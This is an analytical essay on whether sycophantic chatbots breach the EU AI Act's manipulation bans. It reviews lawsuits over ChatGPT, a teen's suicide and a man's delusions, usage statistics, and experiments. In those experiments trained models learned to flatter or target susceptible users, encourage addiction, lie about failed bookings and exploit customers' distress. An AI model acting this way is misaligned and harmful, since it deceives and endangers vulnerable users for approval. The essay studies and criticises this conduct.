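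Sycophancy alone does not explain one exchange well. On 22 March he wrote, "This is false. This is GPT manipulation." A merely sycophantic assistant would have agreed, but GPT-4o allegedly tried to prove that it was real. By then it was continuing in a role that weeks of agreement had helped to create. Legally, that exchange is better described as deception, which would bring the case under the first ban as well.

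OpenAI says its models encourage users to seek real-world help, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026). InternetUA's *ChatGPT переконував чоловіка, що він Ісус* (2026) reports that the chatbot advised Lines to get professional help in some conversations but kept confirming his delusion in others. According to the complaint, ChatGPT recommended seeing a doctor or dentist when he uploaded a photo of his coated tongue in January 2025. The model could therefore recommend professional help, so if it didn't do so when Lines thought he was Jesus, OpenAI will struggle to argue that a suitable reply was beyond the technology of the time.

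Lines also alleges that GPT-4o never reminded him that it was an automated system. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, under the Commission's guidelines on that article, a notice at the start of a conversation may not be enough for users in emotional distress, who may need repeated reminders. A reminder might have helped Lines in the last week of March, when he seemed unsure what he was talking to, but it would have helped less on 1 March, when his delusion was about himself.

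His disability and the significant harm are clear, and the replies plausibly made his episode worse. His case under the second ban would depend mainly on whether his disability was exploited. It would be much stronger if the stored diagnosis had changed the answers, or if OpenAI knew at the time that GPT-4o was confirming delusions. OpenAI's leaders received emails that month from people who thought ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them, which is relevant to what the company knew.

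### Adam Raine

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed on behalf of his parents, he began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. Within a few months he was confiding in it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. When he said that he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". Later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. His parents also allege that it gave him practical information about suicide.

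His age, which ChatGPT had allegedly stored in its memory, puts him in a protected group. It is also easier to argue for him than for Lines that the assistant made use of his vulnerability. In paragraph 116, the European Commission gives the example of a system that imitates human emotions with children, fosters unhealthy attachment and manipulates how much time they spend with it. The vulnerability in that example is a child's ordinary tendency to become attached, so an authority would not have to show that the system used his age in any particular reply. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT and had called it his "primary lifeline".

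OpenAI could reply that it built ChatGPT for the general public, and that the Commission's example describes "deliberate" design features, which the Commission distinguishes from legitimate efforts to keep users engaged. This is a fair reading of the example, but the ban itself also covers unintended effects.

Other allegations are about a failure to react. OpenAI's moderation software allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, yet nothing stopped the conversations. The New York Times reported that OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress at the time. Both could be true, since software can score messages without anyone acting on the scores. The company's awareness matters under the reasoning in paragraph 110, and a score nobody reads is weaker evidence of it than an email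 to the chief executive.

His parents also object to a change that OpenAI allegedly made in May 2024, when it replaced an instruction to refuse to discuss self-harm with one to give users "a space" to feel heard and not to leave the conversation. They say the purpose was to keep users engaged. The change may have a more innocent explanation, since a flat refusal can leave a distressed teenager with nobody to talk to. But staying in the conversation is only safer if the assistant can also disagree with the person, and a company that knew its model tended to validate people had reason to test whether it could disagree before making the change.

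OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the help it suggested included "crisis resources and trusted individuals". OpenAI also argues that he broke its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

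His earlier suicidal thoughts are a strong argument against the claim that ChatGPT made him suicidal, but a weaker one against the claim that it made him more likely to act. They don't clearly help the company under the AI Act, because an authority must consider how vulnerable the person already was. Paragraph 96 also excuses only causes that the provider could not foresee, and he had told ChatGPT about these thoughts.

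The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, but their value depends on when they came and what else the assistant said alongside them. A referral in December does little to offset a reply in the spring that discouraged him from letting his family find out. The argument about disguised intentions is even weaker, because any provider can foresee that a teenager might invent a harmless reason for a question, and an assistant that accepts the reason too easily is being sycophantic in another way.

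Agreement explains only part of what his parents allege. Practical information about suicide would be just as dangerous from a cold, argumentative chatbot. The reply about the sign in his room also went against what he had said he wanted, yet it is the strongest evidence of causation in the complaint because he had explained that he hoped someone would intervene. Sycophancy may have mattered more earlier, by making ChatGPT the confidant whose advice he took. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

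### How many users show signs of crisis

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a typical week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two percentages represent roughly 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small changes in the method could change the figures considerably.

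The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises. If 0.1% of all adults were manic or psychotic in a given week for reasons unrelated to chatbots, the same rate among 800 million users would be 800,000 people, which is more than OpenAI counted. ChatGPT's true effect could still be large, because the software may miss many cases and people in crisis may use ChatGPT more or less than others do.

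The figures are much better evidence of what OpenAI can foresee. A provider that has estimated that half a million of its users may be psychotic or manic each week can't treat a delusional user as unforeseeable. It will also find it harder to deny knowing about the vulnerability, which matters if failing to act on a known vulnerability can count as exploitation.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated analysis to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for distorting beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, value judgments in about 1 in 2,100 and actions in about 1 in 6,000. In some of the worst cases, Claude emphatically agreed with users who believed that others were persecuting them or that they had a special identity, much as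 Lines describes.

These rates are low for a single conversation, but at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 77,000 such conversations daily. The rates measure only the potential for distortion, because the researchers could see what Claude wrote but usually not whether the user already held the belief or what the user did afterwards. They also found that users rated conversations with greater potential for distortion more favourably than others. A provider that trains on such ratings without correcting for this risks rewarding the replies that are worst for vulnerable users.

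### Clinical reports of delusions

Doctors can see what happens to a user outside the conversation. In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), Pierre and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs show that the chatbot encouraged the belief and told her she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication, but the psychosis returned three months later.

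She was still using chatbots heavily when she relapsed, but she had also stopped taking the antipsychotics and gone back to the prescription stimulants she had been taking before the first episode. She had been short of sleep before that episode too. Any of these could have contributed, and one patient's history can't separate their effects. Her case also shows the gap in Article 5(1)(b), because she had no long-term psychotic illness for a chatbot to exploit. An authority might have to rely on her attention deficit disorder, the reason for the stimulants, which had no obvious connection with the delusion.

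Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients in Denmark and found 38 whose use of chatbots had potentially harmful consequences, most often worsening delusions. The true number could be higher, because clinicians don't always ask about chatbots or write down the answer. It could also be lower, because a patient whose delusions are worsening for other reasons may start talking to a chatbot about them.

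The central problem with all this evidence is that the assistant may have only reflected a user's delusion rather than deepened it. Because a sycophantic assistant echoes its user, the transcript would look much the same either way. The order of events helps a little, as it does with Lines, whose doubts came before the replies that dismissed them. Cases that reach a hospital or a court are also a selected group. They leave out people who, for example, told ChatGPT they were prophets, received an enthusiastic answer and soon lost interest.

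Providers have better data than anyone else on how their models affect users in crisis. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August 2025, millions of people changed models almost at once, for reasons unrelated to their mental health. The company could compare signs of delusion in the same users' messages from the weeks before and after. It would have to allow for other differences between the models, and for the paying users who soon went back to GPT-4o. The comparison would not prove what happened to Lines or Raine, but it could show an authority whether a more agreeable model makes such crises worse.

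## Experiments in which training produced manipulation

Lines alleges that ChatGPT made use of his illness, while OpenAI could answer that GPT-4o flattered everyone. Experiments show what kinds of manipulation training can produce, though they can't establish what happened in his conversations. The AI Act may treat three kinds of flattery differently, so we need to separate them.

| Kind of flattery | Example | In laboratories | In deployed assistants |
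|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The assistant praises every business plan | Shown | Shown, for example in ChatGPT in April 2025 |
| Adapted to the individual | It tells a vegan that meat-free cafés always succeed, and a butcher that steakhouses do | Shown | Partly shown, using real users' histories outside the companies' own apps |
| Selective targeting | It reviews most plans honestly and praises only those of people it can sway | Shown, with simulated users | Not shown |

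Flattering all users alike falls more naturally under the ban on manipulative techniques than the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. Flattery adapted to each user is closer to the European Commission's example of "personalised manipulation". Targeting only certain users fits the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities best, and is the hardest to detect because the assistant is honest with most users and testers.

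### A model that learned whom to encourage

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first study to show a language model learning to target susceptible users simply because their approval was the reward. Earlier experiments had mostly found milder sycophancy. The Guidelines cite a slightly older paper on how models can game their training, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), which used a carefully designed series of tasks to test whether models would progress from sycophancy to tampering with their own rewards. According to Williams and colleagues, the models progressed to tampering only in very rare cases. The Williams study supports the Commission's point better because its models reliably manipulated users.

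Williams and colleagues simulated four uses of an assistant. In therapy-style conversations, users described a harmful habit, such as gambling or heavy drinking, and wanted encouragement to continue it. In booking conversations, the assistant's booking tool kept failing, but users knew only what the assistant told them. In the third use, users were wondering whether to try something risky, such as online bingo. In the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their views.

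The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that at first behaved well in nearly every conversation. A language model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, and repeated the process.

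Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging addictions, claiming to have made bookings that had failed, leaving out the drawbacks of risky choices and agreeing with extreme political views. One simulated user, a pharmacist who gambled, was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy and replacing it when she won. The trained model described this as "more like a temporary loan".

In those runs every user rewarded bad advice, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers made most of the simulated therapy users prefer good advice. Each conversation began with a profile of the user, like the notes an assistant keeps in its memory. Some profiles described people who were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The rest described independent people. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them in harmful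 behaviour while advising the others appropriately.

A hypothetical calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 3 and honest advice 7. The average rating is 6.96 if the model gives everyone honest advice, 3.12 if it encourages everyone, and 7.04 if it encourages only the susceptible users. Targeting raises the average only slightly above that for honest advice, but it does so however small the group is, as long as the model can tell who belongs to it.

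The model learned to target susceptible users even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In one follow-up, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target people who liked red. In another, both groups opened their conversations identically, so the model could tell them apart only by their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Half the users in these follow-ups were susceptible, which made the pattern easier to learn.

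The favourite-colour result weakens a test in which an authority replays a user's messages without the stored diagnosis. Even if the answers stayed the same, the model could be responding to something that often accompanies the illness, such as long messages sent at four in the morning. A better test would compare many real users with and without the illness, but the authority would need the provider's data.

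An assistant that behaved exactly like this one might escape the second ban, because gullibility alone doesn't put anyone in a protected group. The first ban seems to fit better, because encouragement that goes only to people who reward it is probably as close to a "purposefully manipulative" technique as training can get without anyone planning it.

### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations decreased only a little. The model did better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was. When only 2% of users were susceptible, training on user feedback did not worsen the model's scores on these tests, even without the safety examples.

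The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Users might never notice this kind of manipulation, whereas they would eventually discover that they had no ticket.

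A provider that trains on thumbs-up clicks can't treat a good score in a public sycophancy test as an adequate precaution, because the test may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. It needs to inspect the conversations it trained on, especially those with the highest ratings. Williams and colleagues advise against optimising for user feedback at all.

When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Some of the reasoning was openly manipulative. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, includes an example in which the model planned to make quitting sound like a bad idea and not to mention the negative consequences. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is uncertain evidence of anything like intent.

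The susceptible users are the weakest part of the study, because the researchers decided what those users would reward. The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit such people if they exist, but not how many exist. In most settings the same small model also played the user, so the trained model may have partly learned the quirks of a simulated user. The conversations had only one or two exchanges, and training on longer ones of up to ten exchanges was unstable. The manipulation also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, though these are still small compared with the leading commercial models.

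Trained models can mislead real people too. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those evaluators faced lower stakes than someone with an addiction, and the models couldn't tailor their answers to individual evaluators.

### Training for sales, hearts and warmth

Training a model to sell things can make it more dishonest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the preferences of simulated customers, voters and social media users. GPT-4o-mini played the whole audience, using 20 invented personalities. The models wrote pairs of messages, the audience chose between them, and training favoured the chosen messages. One of the two training methods also taught the models to predict the audience's comments.

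The study's best-known result pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. After training with the method that used comments, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's in about 56% of contests. The share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, which is the 14% increase. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In Llama's posts, it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

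Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons that El and Zou report, so dishonesty is a common side effect of this training, though often a small one. They also asked real people to choose between product descriptions, and people chose the trained Llama's 520 times out of 925, though they didn't have to spend any money. Each message went to the whole audience, so the experiment provides no evidence of targeting.

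Meta tested training for approval on real users of its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the heart emoji, which users attached to about one in every thousand replies, and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial with at least a million prompts for each version, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness fell by about 16%. Its tone also became noticeably cheerier.

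The model also learned to say goodbye more, because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye to people who hadn't finished. This is harmless compared with encouraging an addiction, but in both cases training reinforced behavior that went along with approval. The result also shows that approval and time spent are different goals, since a chatbot trained to keep people talking would be unlikely to say goodbye early.

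Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy or manipulation, so their trial is not evidence that real users' approval produces either. Their results are still concerning because hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The trial also had separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, which makes it a more realistic test of production training than the main experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which users' approval was the only goal. Such rewards can limit the harm, but OpenAI also used several of them in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic.

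Rewarding long conversations might be riskier. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations in real chat logs went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after one without it. They also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or told users they had some grand significance. This is only a correlation, but a provider that trained on conversation length would still risk rewarding such messages.

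Training can increase sycophancy even when it doesn't reward models for winning approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning, then trained five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. On questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The increase was 11 points when users stated a false belief and 11.9 points when they said they were sad.

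When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so retraining itself did not cause the warm models' loss of accuracy. The warm models did about as well as before on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that ran only those tests would probably miss the problem. The training method resembles what a small firm might do to build a friendly chatbot. Large providers use more elaborate training, which might preserve accuracy better.

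These results make it harder to distinguish uniform flattery from targeting. The models were trained the same way for everyone and were never rewarded for finding sad people, yet sad people received some of the worst answers. An authority could hardly call that exploitation based on the training alone. But a provider that knows about the experiment can foresee which users a warmer personality is most likely to harm.

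### Flattery that follows a stored profile

Assistants can also adapt their flattery to the user without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found this with invented profiles, and *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found it with real ones. The researchers had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave five models either the conversations or a memory profile based on them. The models had to judge personal conflicts from the Reddit forum. With a memory profile, excessive agreement increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

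Some of the increase was unrelated to the user, since Gemini became 9% more agreeable, and Llama 4 Scout 15%, after reading invented conversations. The clearest sign of adaptation to the user came from political questions. When a model could accurately infer a student's politics from earlier chats, its explanations moved towards that student's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Jain and colleagues used real people's data but ran the tests through their own software, so the results may differ in the companies' apps.

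The software that stores a model's memories can make sycophancy much worse. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three commercial memory systems that businesses can add to a model. In simulated conversations, a user expressed a mistaken moral view or a scientific misconception, and the model later answered a question on the same subject. GPT-5.2 switched from a correct moral judgment to the user's mistaken one in 5.7% of cases when it could see the whole earlier conversation, and in 41.2% when it saw only notes from the memory system Mem0. On scientific and medical questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

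Bensal's team at the AI company Writer thinks the main cause is that the software shortens conversations badly. It keeps the user's opinion and drops the assistant's objection, so the opinion later reaches the model as an established fact about the user. Legally, this looks more like a defect than a scheme to influence anyone. But a business that adds such software to someone else's model can't put all the blame on the model's maker.

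### Targeting on instruction

Current commercial models can target people's weaknesses when a business gives them a goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) told 15 models to steer customers of fictional companies towards an option the models would not otherwise have recommended. For example, an airline customer choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher said that money was extremely tight. One model had recommended the refund every time, but when told to promote the voucher, it suggested the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

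To check whether this was targeting, Jiang and colleagues compared each customer with one who said the opposite, for example that money was no problem. Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money trouble as leverage more often than they used the opposite statement. For the newest Gemini model, the hidden goal increased this use by 19.4 points more for distressed customers than for calm ones, and by 21.6 points more for customers short of money than for those with plenty. Two recent GPT models showed no significant targeting, so providers can evidently prevent it.

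In the basic instruction, the business told the model only which option to sell, and the model used the customer's troubles without being told to. Severe money trouble, unlike gullibility, may also qualify a customer for protection under the second ban. But the customers were invented, each exchange had a single reply, and nobody measured whether real people would take the voucher. The setup also differs from ordinary sycophancy, where no one has asked the assistant to sell anything.

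There is much less evidence that training has produced selective targeting in an assistant people actually use. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known early cases of chatbots encouraging dangerous acts came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. These were companion apps, and the connection could be a coincidence. Testing for selective targeting in ChatGPT or Gemini would require the provider's records of which users gave approval, what the assistant had written to them, and which of those conversations were later used for training.

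## Who bears intent when nobody designed the manipulation

The AI Act's first ban on manipulation applies to "purposefully manipulative" techniques, and normally only people have purposes. Ordinary sycophancy is hard to trace to a person with that purpose, because nobody set out to build a model that praises bad business plans. If "purposefully" requires a person who meant to manipulate, most victims of sycophancy can rely only on the ban on deception, which is little help to someone like the man who read his girlfriend's messages.

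### What "purposefully" can mean

In paragraph 69 of its Guidelines, the European Commission applies the ban to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A model may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, as well as by exploiting the feedback used to train it. The Commission is slightly more cautious about deception, saying in paragraph 73 that the ban "may also cover" systems that deceive people unintentionally.

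The Act refers to techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. In paragraph 82, the European Commission says the objective may belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself, "within the implicit objectives it may pursue". This idea comes from the Act's definition of an AI system, which allows for implicit as well as explicit objectives. An assistant might have the explicit objective of answering questions and, because of its training, the implicit objective of keeping users pleased.

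Companies have a good reply based on the wording of Article 5(1)(a), where "objective" and "effect" describe the distortion of behaviour and "purposefully" describes the technique. A shop might deliberately add a fake countdown clock to its website to make shopping more exciting, without meaning anyone to panic and buy a sofa they can't afford. It would have used the technique purposefully, but the distortion would be only an effect. If the Court of Justice read the ban this way, "purposefully" and "effect" would each have a function, and the ban wouldn't cover a technique that nobody chose, however bad its effects.

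The best argument that a technique nobody designed can still be purposeful is that it can be systematic. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a definition of intent that doesn't require a mind. A system intends a behaviour if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. The definition is meant to distinguish manipulation that happens by chance from manipulation that is part of a regular pattern. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a proposal written while the law was still a draft, uses the same idea to explain "purposefully". The Commission cites Carroll and colleagues in paragraph 69, though only for its point about training data.

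On this reading, "purposeful" still excludes some behavior, such as a model threatening one user in a million for no reason anyone can find. But a model that praises most of the business plans that users present as their own may well be using a purposeful technique.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure this kind of intent. One test they discuss is whether a system adapts when its actions would have different results. An authority could tell an assistant that the café owner hates compliments and gives high ratings only to blunt criticism, then submit her plan again. If the assistant now mentions the rent, it could find the problem all along and had fitted its verdict to her taste. If it keeps praising the plan, the flattery looks more like a fixed habit. A good assistant should also change its tone for a user who wants bluntness, so the authority should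 compare only the assistant's opinions of the plan.

### The exception for incidental behaviour

The exception for "merely incidental" manipulation also requires appropriate precautions, and its scope depends on what "incidental" means. The word can mean that something happens by chance or that it is a by-product of something else. Sycophancy is incidental only in the second sense, as a by-product of training models to be helpful.

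The European Commission's guidance makes it hard to argue that by-products of training are incidental, as a provider probably would. Just before the exception, the Commission gives the example of a model that learns to manipulate people because this games their feedback. That manipulation is also a by-product of training, so on the provider's reading the Commission would include and exclude the same behaviour within a few lines. Carroll and colleagues use "incidentally" for behaviour that occurs by random chance, for example. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) similarly counts manipulation that a system's objective rewards, but not manipulation that happens by error.

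Most sycophancy is therefore not incidental, which counts against providers. It is regular enough to measure, training often rewards it, and developers have known about it for years. Yang and colleagues found that much of it comes from example conversations rather than preference training, but this hardly helps providers, since paragraph 69 also names training data as a source. Some misplaced praise is still incidental. An assistant that overrates a user's poem because it can't tell good poems from bad ones is making a mistake, and would presumably overrate a stranger's poem too.

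Suppose a provider finds that its assistant overpraises 40 of every 100 weak business plans, and retrains it until the number falls to 2. Strictly, the retraining doesn't help the provider qualify for the exception, because precautions count only when the behaviour is incidental in the first place. In practice it probably would, since the two remaining cases look more like errors than a pattern. The retraining also makes significant harm less likely, which helps the provider under a separate condition of the ban.

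Another limit in Recital 29, as published on the European Commission's website, is that it "may not be possible to assume" an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from factors external to the AI system and outside the provider's or deployer's control. An authority might infer that it can assume an intention when the cause lies inside the system. Michael Lines's belief that he was the son of man came from outside the system, but the model produced the reply suggesting a "spiritual calling".

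That inference is weak. The recital doesn't specify when an intention may be assumed, and recitals help interpret a law but don't add obligations to it. In paragraph 96 of the Guidelines, the European Commission treats the same sentence as a rule about causation, which avoids the question of anyone's state of mind. Recital 29 does make clear that neither the provider nor the deployer needs to have intended significant harm, so any intent that "purposefully" requires concerns the technique rather than the harm.

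### Accounts of manipulation

Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be intentional. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) compares the main accounts. The table applies them to the praise for the café plan and to the man who, ten minutes before giving a speech, asked an assistant to tell him it was good.

| Account | Influence is manipulative if | The café plan | The speech |
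|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | The person is unaware of it, or could not easily notice it | Probably, because she sees the praise but not the reason for it | No, because he asked for it |
| Bypassing reason | It avoids conscious deliberation | Unclear, because she weighed the praise as if it were advice | Perhaps, because it works on his nerves |
| Trickery | Someone intends to cause a mistaken belief, desire or emotion | Only if someone intended the mistake | No |
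| Indifference | It aims to be effective, and the aim of showing the person reasons doesn't explain how it works | Yes | Perhaps, because it calms him without giving reasons |

Hidden influence is probably the most popular account of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. Sycophancy only partly fits this definition. The objective is hidden, because the café owner doesn't know that training rewarded the assistant for approval, but the assistant was steering her only towards liking its answer.

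Klenk thinks secrecy is the wrong test for manipulation. An estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies may be manipulating buyers even if they know what the smell is for. The test also makes victims responsible for spotting the influence. Applied to sycophancy, it would suggest that flattery is no longer manipulative once users see the notice "this assistant tends to agree with you", even if they still believe the flattery.

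The trickery account has the opposite problem, because it requires someone who intends to trick. Klenk describes software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically publishes the most effective one. That version may use a nasty trick to increase sales, although the owner never looked at it and didn't intend to trick anyone. OpenAI's user trial in April 2025 similarly favoured the version people liked without showing why they liked it.

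Klenk's own account, indifference, covers both cases. The manipulator wants an effect and uses whatever produces it, without caring whether the method helps the other person see reasons for and against. Klenk argues that the account can also apply to a machine, by asking what its means of influence is for. A video site's next recommendation is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching rather than to show them why the video is worth their time. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human approval from the start, but Klenk thought it pursued no goal beyond predicting text, and so considered manipulation by ChatGPT only a future worry.

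One objection is that this account covers too much. Few people would call it manipulative to smile at a customer or tell a nervous speaker he'll be fine, though neither gives anyone reasons. Commercial assistants are also only partly indifferent to reasons, since Sharma and colleagues found that raters favoured truthful answers as well as agreeable ones. Under a narrower version, the test would be whether the assistant ignored reasons at the point where the user relied on them. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* describes sycophancy on legal questions as the system bending its assessment towards the conclusion the user signals she wants, even though her preference should have no bearing on the outcome. The café owner's hopes are relevant to how gently the assistant criticises her plan, but not to whether the plan includes rent.

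The European Commission's definition of manipulative techniques covers those that "objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. This is closer to accounts of manipulation as indifference than to accounts of it as trickery, because it depends on what the technique does and doesn't require anyone to have planned to cause a mistake.

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by four features (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) rather than by a single test. Their account of incentives is the most useful for sycophancy. A system has an incentive to change something if changing it is a means to a higher reward. The assistant's answer pleases the café owner, partly by persuading her that her plan is good, and she clicks thumbs-up. Changing her opinion of the plan is therefore a means to the reward. Signing the lease comes later and doesn't add to the reward.

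This weakens the provider's argument that an assistant that aims to please isn't aiming to influence. Pleasing people about their plans usually involves changing what they believe about those plans, and the Commission treats forming beliefs as part of making decisions. The argument is weaker still if training rewards return visits over several months. Carroll and colleagues warn that longer periods give a system more opportunities to manipulate, and after several months the owner may be coming back every day to discuss the café.

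Covertness and harm add less to the analysis. Sycophancy is probably covert, because few people recognise flattery or know how training produces it. Harm is harder to judge. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it, which raises the same doubts about causation in the café owner's case as before. They leave open whether manipulation has to be harmful. The Act does not depend on the answer, because it makes significant harm a separate condition.

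### Companies that act through software

Even if a technique can be purposeful without a human purpose, a court may want to know what the company intended. The law usually treats employees' states of mind as the company's. If a salesman lies to a customer at work, the lie can count as the company's, under a doctrine American lawyers call *respondeat superior*. Diamantis points out in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* that this fails when software does the salesman's job, because software is not an employee and has no state of mind. A company could then escape liability by replacing people with algorithms, even if it treated its customers as before.

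Diamantis's remedy, detailed in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, is to treat a company that uses algorithms to do employees' jobs as having the same state of mind as a company whose employees behave the same way. Suppose a bank pays 200 advisers according to customer ratings, and they learn to praise every business plan, even when they can see that it leaves out rent. A court would easily find that the advisers knew their praise was misleading and that the bank was responsible. On Diamantis's theory, a company whose assistant does the same should be treated the same way.

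The comparison helps more with deception than with manipulation. The advisers wanted good ratings and didn't care whether anyone opened a café, so even in the human version nobody's purpose was to get customers to invest. What the advisers noticed also matters, since one who overlooked the missing rent would only be incompetent. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is evidence that it had the right answer available, such as the written reasoning where Tang and colleagues usually found the correct position.

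*CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models, similarly distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. In one, the model agrees with a user even though its written reasoning shows the user is wrong. In the other, it uses praise to build false trust in pursuit of a preset goal. Only the second would satisfy someone who insisted on a purpose beyond pleasing the user.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose two ways for the law to handle AI programs, which have no intentions. The law could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it could drop the intent requirement and instead require reasonable care from the people who design, train and run the program. They argue that laws consider a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human freedom. If every honest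 mistake about a politician were defamation, people would be afraid to speak. This reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no such freedom and can't be scared out of speaking.

The presumption would decide the café case too quickly. People foreseeably act on praise, so the assistant would count as intending the investment, and the word "purposefully" would exclude almost nothing. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that authorities should interpret Article 5 narrowly. Requiring reasonable care fits the Guidelines better, because what the provider could foresee and what it did about it already matter under them. But although programs can't fear liability, developers can, and a company that feared being sued over every kind word might build an assistant that never encouraged anyone.

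Still, Ayres and Balkin convincingly answer a company that says there was no intent behind its software's praise. They argue that replacing a human worker with an AI should not reduce the care anyone owes customers.

### What the provider wanted, knew or ignored

American criminal law ranks fault as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. These categories help describe how much blame a provider deserves for sycophancy it didn't plan, though they don't bind an EU authority.

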